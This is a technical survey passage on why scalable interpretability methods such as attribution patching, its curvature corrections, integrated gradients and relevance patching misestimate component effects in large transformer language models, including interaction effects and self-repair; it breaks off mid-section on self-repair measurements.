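# Limits of Scalable Interpretability Tools on Emergent, Non-Linear Behaviour in Very Large Neural Networks

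## Non-linearity, emergence and the cost of looking inside a large network

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Such a model develops its procedures during training, which improves its predictions by adjusting billions of parameters, the numbers that define the network and stay fixed after training. Because nobody writes these procedures, researchers have to find out afterwards what they are.

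Researchers with full access to a model can read every parameter, record every activation (the numbers the network computes while processing an input), and change any of these numbers to see what happens. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that any neuroscientist would envy such data, yet it still does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal with it.

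Exact methods exist for part of this analysis, but they require too much computation on large models. The tools that do run at that scale reduce computation by treating the network as simpler, and usually more linear, than it is. How much this simplification matters depends on where the network is non-linear and what someone wants to know about it.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation that follows in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the residual stream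 is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A head compares the current position with each earlier one, gets a score for each, and passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the earlier vectors in those proportions, after multiplying each by a fixed matrix. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with x_j for the vector at position j and W for the fixed matrix:

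head output at position i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j W, where the weights a_ij come from the softmax

The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and applies an activation function, which is close to zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. The neuron then scales a fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the residual stream. Before each block, a normalisation step divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its overall size to keep the numbers in a workable range.

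A function is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Only some steps of a transformer are linear.

| Step | Linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a block's output to the residual stream | Yes | Plain addition |
| Moving information with given attention weights | Yes | A weighted sum and a fixed matrix |
| Computing the attention weights | No | Softmax, applied to products of activations |
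| MLP neuron | No | The activation function bends |
| Normalisation | No | The divisor depends on the vector itself |
| Converting the final vector to logits | Yes | A fixed matrix |

Normalisation is the easiest failure of linearity to see, because doubling every entry of the input vector leaves the output unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues note that the step becomes affine (linear apart from an added constant) if one treats the divisor as fixed. Elhage and colleagues treat attention similarly in a thought experiment that leaves out normalisation. They imagine running a small model without MLPs and recording its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

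In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze all three non-linear steps at the values they took on one input, in models up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. This left one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and summing the results reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. However, the matrices don't work even for inputs close to the original, because a different input would have produced different frozen values. An exact linear account of one output can therefore be of very little help in predicting what the model would do if anything changed.

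In some layers, the non-linear step contributes little to a model's predictions. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced the MLP of one layer at a time with the best-fitting linear map, in models from 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of error at predicting text. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest rise was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%. Balogh also could not identify in advance which words needed the non-linear step. A list drawn up from one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation (0.041) with the results on another set, because the same word needed the non-linear step in some contexts and not in others.

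So a linear approximation of an MLP will often be about right, but it will fail in places that are hard to predict. The experiment covers only small models, and perplexity is an average over ordinary text. A rare behaviour could depend entirely on the few non-linear cases and barely affect that average.

### Three different things under two words

Researchers use "non-linear" and "emergent" for at least three different properties, and readers fairly often mistake a result about one for a result about another.

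One is a non-additive response, in which the effect of a change is not proportional to its size, or the effects of several changes do not sum. For example, a bank deposit box with two locks opens only when both keys are turned, so someone who tests the keys one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Many interpretability tools assume that a network stores each concept as a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and that projecting an activation onto this vector gives the strength of the concept. Some concepts have a non-linear representation, which has another shape, such as a circle. The hours on a clock face lie on a circle, and each hour can be identified from its position. No single direction captures this information, because 10 and 2 are at the same height and measuring along any other straight line also puts the hours out of order.

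Emergent behaviour, finally, is an ability or tendency that nobody trained for directly, or one that appears abruptly with more training or a larger model. Water that loses heat steadily stays liquid degree after degree and then freezes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found both usages, the untrained and the abrupt, in the literature on language models. Their example of the abrupt kind is three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. (Whether such jumps are real or come from the way the tests are scored is a matter of dispute.)

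Krakauer and colleagues object to this vocabulary. They argue that in complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a new and shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic detail, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. Most work on language models uses the looser sense, but the stricter one is more relevant to interpretability. A tool may find a short, accurate description of a behaviour if one exists, but otherwise every readable summary will leave something out, however good the tool.

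The three properties do not always occur together, so a tool can fail on one and succeed on another. A concept can have a clear direction but a threshold effect on the answer, which stays the same until the concept is strong enough and then flips. Projection onto that direction measures the concept correctly, but an estimate based on proportional effects gives the wrong value for its influence. If a concept is instead represented on a circle, searching for its direction recovers only part of it, while copying the whole activation from one run to another transfers the concept whatever its shape. An ability that appears suddenly in training may also depend on components whose effects simply add.

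### Activation patching and what it costs

The standard exact method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component (a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer's MLP) with its saved value. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so patching components that deal only with those does not affect the result. Taking the saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model keeps track of the language.

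Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a component n as a difference between two measurements:

I(n) = L(model on the clean prompt, with n set to its value on the other prompt) − L(model on the clean prompt)

Here L is the metric, which can be any number that measures the behaviour being studied. A common choice is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" before the replacement and 1 higher after it, the effect is −3. A component's overall contribution is the size of this effect, averaged over many pairs of prompts.

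Patching requires no assumptions about slopes or directions. Everything after the replaced component runs through the network's real softmax, activation functions and normalisation, so researchers use patching as the reference for methods that need less compute. However, the result is exact only for the effect of replacing that one component on the chosen metric and prompts.

Patching requires a separate forward pass, or run of the model, for each component. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained at DeepMind and described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 80 layers. Each layer's MLP has 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 neurons, for a total of about 2.6 million. Every neuron has a separate activation at each token position, so a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.6 million × 1,024, or roughly 2.7 billion, activations to patch. Kramár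 and colleagues give the same figure.

Patching every neuron on that single prompt would take roughly two thirds as much computation as training the model. By the usual rule, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, of which a forward pass accounts for about 2. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Patching every neuron takes 2.7 billion forward passes of 1,024 tokens each, or about 3.8 × 10²³ operations. Skipping the layers below each patch and the tokens before it saves about three quarters of this on average, but one pair of prompts still takes about a sixth of the training computation, and each further pair takes as much again. Testing neurons two at a time, to catch cases like the deposit box, would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ runs.

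Coarser questions are affordable. Patching the output of each layer's whole MLP at each position takes only 80 × 1,024 = 81,920 runs, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting at that level and moving to finer components later. But a layer is too large a unit to explain much. For anything finer, the tools that scale take one or more of five shortcuts:

1. Use a slope: attribution patching measures how steeply the metric rises or falls with each activation and assumes a straight line from there, so that two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for all 2.7 billion neurons at once.
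2. Change one part at a time: a sweep over single components leaves out the pairs and larger groups, whose number grows far faster than the number of components.
3. Assume directions: a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, gives researchers a list of candidate concepts to study in place of the whole space of activations.
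4. Hold part of the computation fixed: with attention weights and normalisation frozen at their values for one prompt, much of what remains is linear, and researchers can add up contributions without running the model again.
5. Let a model write the description: a language model reads the data on a component and puts its apparent role into words, because no team of people could label millions of components by hand.

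### How anyone can tell that a tool has missed something

An explanation's sounding right is weak evidence that it is correct. Sharkey and colleagues criticise researchers in the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and they list convincing interpretations that later proved false. Four other kinds of evidence are stronger.

The most direct sign of error is disagreement with an exact intervention. Kramár and colleagues ranked attention components of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, once by the slope estimate and once by actual patching. Some components with large true effects came out near the bottom of the estimated ranking, many of them in heads where the softmax had flattened out and the local slope was close to zero. This check is hard to dispute, but it needs the computation that the tool was meant to avoid, so on the largest models researchers can run it only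 on a sample. It also has the limits of patching itself. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that when patching a head moves a logit difference by 0.5, the experiment does not show that the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Two methods that both change one part at a time can therefore agree perfectly and both miss how the parts interact.

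Unexplained error is easier to measure. Researchers replace a model's activations with the tool's reconstruction of them, let the model continue, and record how much its performance drops. This works at any size; OpenAI researchers have done it with a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4. However, the size of the drop does not identify what the reconstruction missed. A small average error could be harmless noise, or it could contain an entire rare behaviour.

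A third check is to test the tool on a model whose mechanism is already known. Researchers can compile a short program into the weights of a small transformer, run the tool on it, and compare its output with the program. Failing this test counts heavily against a tool, because the mechanism is known and the network is easy to interpret by the field's standards. But a tool that passes may still fail on a network of a hundred billion parameters, because what training produces there may have little in common with a compiled program of a few steps.

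The remaining test is whether the explanation predicts what the model will do on new inputs, how its output will change when someone switches off a component, and which unusual inputs will make it fail. Sharkey and colleagues go further and want interpretability tools to compete with other methods on real tasks that were not chosen to favour the tools. They report that such comparisons remain uncommon and that existing tools have not proved consistently useful in them. Prediction comes closest to the reason for wanting an explanation, and researchers can test it on a model of any size. However, a failed prediction does not by itself show which of the five shortcuts caused the failure.

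## Estimating causal effects with gradients

Attribution patching avoids the billions of runs that exact patching would take, but it assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activations. Researchers have measured how badly this assumption fails and tried several corrections, mostly on models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

### How the estimate works

Take the Colosseum and Louvre prompts again, with the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" as the metric.

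1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and save every activation again.
3. Work backwards through the Colosseum run, from the metric to the first layer, and compute a gradient for each activation. The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes per unit of change in that activation.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between its two saved activations by its gradient.

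In symbols, with L for the metric and n for the component:

estimate(n) = (n on the other prompt − n on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂n

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and its gradient is 0.8. The estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2, so patching this neuron should cut the lead of "Rome" by 1.2. If the component is a vector, the estimate is the sum of the products for its entries.

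The backward pass is the same one that training uses. It computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer above, so a single pass gives the gradient of every activation in the network. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four.

Attribution patching estimates the effect with a first-order Taylor expansion. The value of a smooth function at some distance from a known point equals its value at that point, plus the slope times the distance, plus half the second derivative times the distance squared, plus further terms. Attribution patching drops every term after the slope term. This is accurate for tiny changes, but the change here is the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, which may not be small.

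The estimate often serves as a filter. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by their estimates and then patching the top ones exactly. An overestimate wastes one run, but an underestimate is worse because nobody goes back to check a component near the bottom of the list.

### Flat regions and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which an important component can end up there. The first is the flattened softmax that hid attention components in Pythia-12B. It arises when one token's score is far above the others. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens. Its weight on the first token is then a sigmoid of the difference s between the two scores:

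weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

On the clean prompt, s is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998. Patching the first token's key (the vector that the head compares with the current position to get a score) moves s to −2 and the weight to 0.119. The weight falls by 0.878, and the head now attends mostly to the other token. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is about 0.0025, so multiplying it by the step of −8 gives a gradient estimate of −0.020, which misses 98% of the change.

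Adding the second-order term brings the prediction to only about −0.10, because the curve has almost no slope or bend at 6 and its steep part lies several units away. Adding more terms doesn't fix the estimate either, because the Taylor series of a sigmoid around 6 converges only within a distance of about 6.8, and the step here is 8.

The second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel, and it can happen without a flat region. The direct effect comes from what the component adds to the residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from later layers that use this addition. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. The indirect path runs through more softmaxes and activation functions, so its estimate is less accurate. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated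 total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, addresses both problems. For keys and queries (the vectors used to compute the attention scores), it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only from the attention weights onwards. In the two-token example this gives the full −0.878, and doing it for every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes. For cancellation, AtP* uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Zeroing the gradient through the layer that carried the −0.99 gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average.

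One test on Pythia-12B patched activations from a prompt about Beijing and China into one about Barcelona and Spain. Recomputing the softmax recovered most of the attention components that the plain estimate had missed, and GradDrop helped most with neurons. Of the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop is less useful over many prompts because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and averaging removes much of it.

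Even with both repairs, the estimates can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues add a test. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, then repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest, each in a single run. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a statistical test to turn these differences into an upper bound on the largest effect that could still be hidden. Testing many components in each run keeps the amount of computation manageable. However, the bound relies on the effects within a subset roughly adding up, which is not the case for components that matter only in combination.

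### Measuring the error and correcting for curvature

These results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy had tried this earlier in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scoring edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. When the researchers gradually moved the activation for one badly overestimated edge from one value to the other, the metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

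Even so, keeping the edges with the highest estimates worked better overall than ACDC, an automated search based on exact patching, at recovering circuits (sets of components and connections that carry out a task) that other researchers had found by hand. ACDC did better on one of the three tasks. The ranking can evidently be useful even when the estimated sizes are far off, but a badly chosen metric makes it useless. For example, a metric that measures how far the output has moved from the original is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its slope there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

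The most detailed account of the errors so far comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Write δ for the change in a component's activation. The error then splits into two parts:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how strongly the metric curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ, provided H does not change too abruptly between the unpatched and patched activations.

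Zhang and Wang add ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, which removes the quadratic part of the error. Computing the whole Hessian matrix H would take a lot of compute, but the correction requires only its product with δ. This product can be found by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimate took 2.8 times as long to compute as plain attribution patching.

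When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot. A multi-step version therefore divides the move into K equal steps, recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. The bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K². In the two-token example, a single correction gives −0.10, while five steps give −0.92, fairly close to the true value of −0.878.

They tested both versions on three tasks. In the names task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the years task, it is given a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1732, and has to finish it with a later year. In the third task, it has to recall facts. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

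| Task | Model | Slope only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 (124M) | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Years | GPT-2 (124M) | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Years | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
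| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On names, the plain estimate is off by 15% to 22% in every model, although the largest has more than 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B has an error of about 20% on names and on years, but 53% on facts. Five-step correction removes 82% of its error on names but lowers its error on facts only to 49%. On years, the smallest model has the largest error. The table shows no sign that bigger models are harder to approximate, but the largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, so this may not hold for models with several hundred billion.

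Some of the contrast between tasks may come from the prompts. For names, the second prompt swapped the two people. For facts and years, it replaced the third token with a random one, which is a cruder change and can push activations a long way. When Zhang and Wang instead swapped one landmark for another in factual prompts, a single correction cut the average error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M. (These averages cover all heads, not only the five most important, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.)

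### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the curvature of the component's own function. For neurons, they compared the second derivative of the metric, which depends on everything downstream, with that of the neuron's activation function alone. The first was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the activation function left errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

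Their other measurements suggest that the conclusion is too strong. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it just after. On Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Only the neuron's own activation function lies between the two points, so for neurons most of the error does seem to be local.

The comparison of curvatures also leaves out a factor. The curvature of a neuron's activation function affects the metric's curvature only after being multiplied by the metric's slope with respect to the neuron's output, and this slope differs in size and sign between neurons. Even if all the curvature were local, the activation function's second derivative alone would poorly predict the total. The Hessian-vector product includes both local and downstream curvature, so the correction does not depend on how much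 of the curvature is local. For neurons, however, patching after the activation function is a remedy that takes less computation, and Kramár and colleagues had already adopted it.

For attention heads, however, Zhang and Wang and Kramár and colleagues can both be right, because they patched different components. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which the head computes after its own softmax, so saturation in that softmax could not affect their results. Kramár and colleagues patched keys and queries, which feed straight into the softmax.

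The error also depends on the kind of component. On Pythia-410M, it was typically 4.1% for a single head but 45.4% for the entire residual stream at one position. Replacing more of the network's state usually means a larger change, and a linear approximation is less accurate over larger changes.

The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and call the result a reliability score:

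reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable. Flagging everything above 0.3 on Pythia-410M caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The flags are still useful for choosing which components to measure more carefully.

One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 detects repeated words, which matters for the names task. By exact patching, it has an effect of 0.765 and ranks 7th of 144 heads. The plain estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit. Its reliability score was 1.32. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th. When the score is high, a correction often removes only part of the error. In the two-token example, the score is about 4, which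 clearly indicates an unreliable estimate, but one correction closes only a tenth of the gap.

### Integrated gradients, relevance patching and measured corrections

Instead of correcting a slope from one end of the path, integrated gradients averages the slopes all along it:

true effect = ∫₀¹ δ · ∇M(a + tδ) dt

Here M is the metric, a is the activation on the clean prompt, and t runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full patch). The equation is exact, so the only approximation comes from measuring the slope at a finite number of points. In the two-token example, measuring it at the start of each tenth of the path gives an estimate of −0.83.

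Integrating separately for each head takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points for each head requires 10,240 forward and backward passes for a single prompt. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days per task, while their single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. Exact activation patching needs just one forward pass per head, so integrating separately takes more compute than the measurement it approximates and makes sense only as a reference for comparison in experiments. A faster variant moves all components along their paths together and needs ten passes in total, but each component's score then includes its interactions with the other moving components.

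The five-step correction and ten-point integration take the same amount of compute. On the smaller models, where it was feasible to run both, they were about equally accurate in seven of nine comparisons, and the correction was more accurate in the other two. Both should approach the true effect as the steps get finer. On the names task in Pythia-410M, however, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. An error that persists with finer steps probably has a source other than curvature, perhaps a mismatch between the intervention used to compute the reference values and the one that the gradients describe. The same may be true of the facts task, where both methods' errors stayed near 64% on that model. If so, the 49% for Llama-3.1-8B overstates how non-linear factual recall is.

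Relevance patching uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces each gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes the output's value back through the network layer by layer and is designed to keep the total constant. The rules treat the normalisation divisor and the attention weights as fixed numbers. At an activation function, they use the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. Golden's frozen networks use much the same idea, but *RelP* uses the frozen coefficients to predict the effect of a change.

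On the names task, relevance patching raised the correlation between the estimated and exact effects of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956, with no extra passes through the network. In Pythia-70M, it also found circuits for subject-verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from ten-point integrated gradients. A high correlation does not guarantee that the estimates are the right size, however, since estimates that were all double the exact effects would correlate perfectly with them.

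The rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance patching misses any effect that a patch has by changing them. In the two-token example, its estimate is exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did find smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLPs and the residual stream. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their table on the grounds that it works at a different level of detail, so there is no direct comparison with the Hessian correction.

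*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents the most recent repair, which uses patterns in the errors to correct the estimates, without modelling the curve. On a given prompt, many components' estimates are wrong in the same direction. The method exactly patches a small sample of components, ranging from the lowest-ranked to the highest, and adds the median error to the estimates for all components that remain unmeasured. It uses the rest of its budget to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

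With 256 exact measurements per layer, this correction lowered the error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time patching the components with the largest estimates and leaving the other estimates uncorrected. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in any of these correction tests, measuring 1% of the neurons in each layer reduced the error by 14% to 18%. The measured components have to be a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the results got worse in eight of nine settings, and the error nearly doubled on two tasks.

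Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. If the estimate of a head's effect is too low on several factual questions, it will probably be too low on the next one. Learning these errors from a set of earlier prompts cut the error in heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Second-order correction achieved little on the same task. The two results come from different models and use different measures of error, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an error can be regular enough to learn even when it can't be predicted from the slope and curvature at the starting point.

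On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned corrections made the averages 52% worse. Zhang and colleagues link this to how they chose components to measure, which favoured those with large estimates. They also project that the initial measurements save more work than they require only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, so a researcher with a few dozen examples would do better to patch the top candidates directly.

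### What it means to have found a component

Better estimates help researchers identify which components affect the output, but a large effect is only weak evidence of what a component computes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined a procedure that trains a direction so that copying only the part of an activation along it from another prompt switches the model's answer. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying this part shifted the choice between "great" and "terrible" three times as far as copying the entire activation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The training had rewarded larger effects and had produced a direction with this property. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect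 of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is an older study that shows how far locating components can take researchers on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, an ability that appears only at scale. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version managed 26%, about what guessing gives. The smaller model reached 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability probably appears only in larger models because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard.

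Lieberum and colleagues could measure the direct effect of every component in Chinchilla from one run, without attribution patching, because the logits are a sum of contributions from its 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs when the final normalisation divisor is held fixed. Of these components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter. Patching all 45 together from one question into another recovered almost all of the model's performance. However, the direct effects were an imperfect guide to importance. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when the researchers patched them one at a time, and they found no satisfying explanation for the difference.

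The most interesting of the 32 heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. To find out how these heads recognise the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues compressed their queries, keys and values to three dimensions each, with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If position were all that mattered, replacing A, B, C and D with random letters should not change how the heads work. When the researchers made this change, position explained only part of what the heads did, and knowing which heads to study had not been enough to explain the rest.

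## Effects that only appear when several parts act together

Activation patching measures the effect of replacing one component, and attribution patching estimates it. Neither predicts what happens when two components change together, because the two effects may not add up. The difference is called their interaction:

interaction of A and B = effect of changing both − effect of changing A alone − effect of changing B alone

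If the interaction is zero, the two single tests already predict the joint one. Redundant components are the clearest case where they don't. Suppose that either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer:

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly, and a and b are each 1 if the corresponding head is working and 0 if it has been removed. In a normal run, a = b = 1.

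| Removed | y | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| Head A | 1 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −1 |

Removing both heads changes y by −1, while removing either one alone changes it by 0, so the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1, the entire effect. The gradient doesn't show this effect either, because the slope of y with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is 1. Correcting for each component's own curvature changes nothing, because y is linear in a for any fixed b. Only the mixed second derivative, which describes how the slope for a changes with b, is nonzero. Zhang and Wang note that patching several components jointly adds such cross terms to the error. Their correction omits these terms because measuring them for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products.

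Testing one part at a time can sometimes detect an interaction if the test starts from a different state. If both heads have been removed, restoring either one brings the answer back. If the deposit box with two locks starts with both keys turned, turning back either one locks it. Testing from both starting points catches both cases but misses combinations of them. If the model needs A or B, and also C or D, then removing any one of the four from a working model has no effect, and neither does restoring any one of them to a model that has lost all four.

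Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. A set of 1,000 components, about the number of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At 1.7 seconds per test, a realistic speed for one GPU on a model of that size, the pairs would take ten days and the triples nine years. Testing only pairs can miss effects, because when three heads are redundant, removing any two of them changes nothing.

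### Later layers that make up for a missing one

Real language models show something close to the redundancy in the example. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the same design as Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of information they use.

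When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer, later layers partly compensated for the loss. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was replaced. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, replacing an attention layer that adds 2.0 to the logit lowers it by only 0.6.

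McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model. In self-repair proper, a later part does nothing while the earlier one works and takes over when it fails. In erasure, the later part is always active and cancels some of what the earlier one writes, so removing the earlier part also removes the cancellation. Erasure is a real case of direct and indirect effects cancelling, which can hide a component from attribution patching. The mix depends on depth. In earlier layers, the growth of other attention layers played a larger role, while at layer 23 of 32 almost the entire response came from MLPs.

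An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues observed how other layers responded when one was removed, but did not remove a layer together with its apparent replacement. Removing both would have measured their interaction directly.

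Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation at a finer grain and on ordinary text. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and measured the part of the expected loss that failed to appear:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

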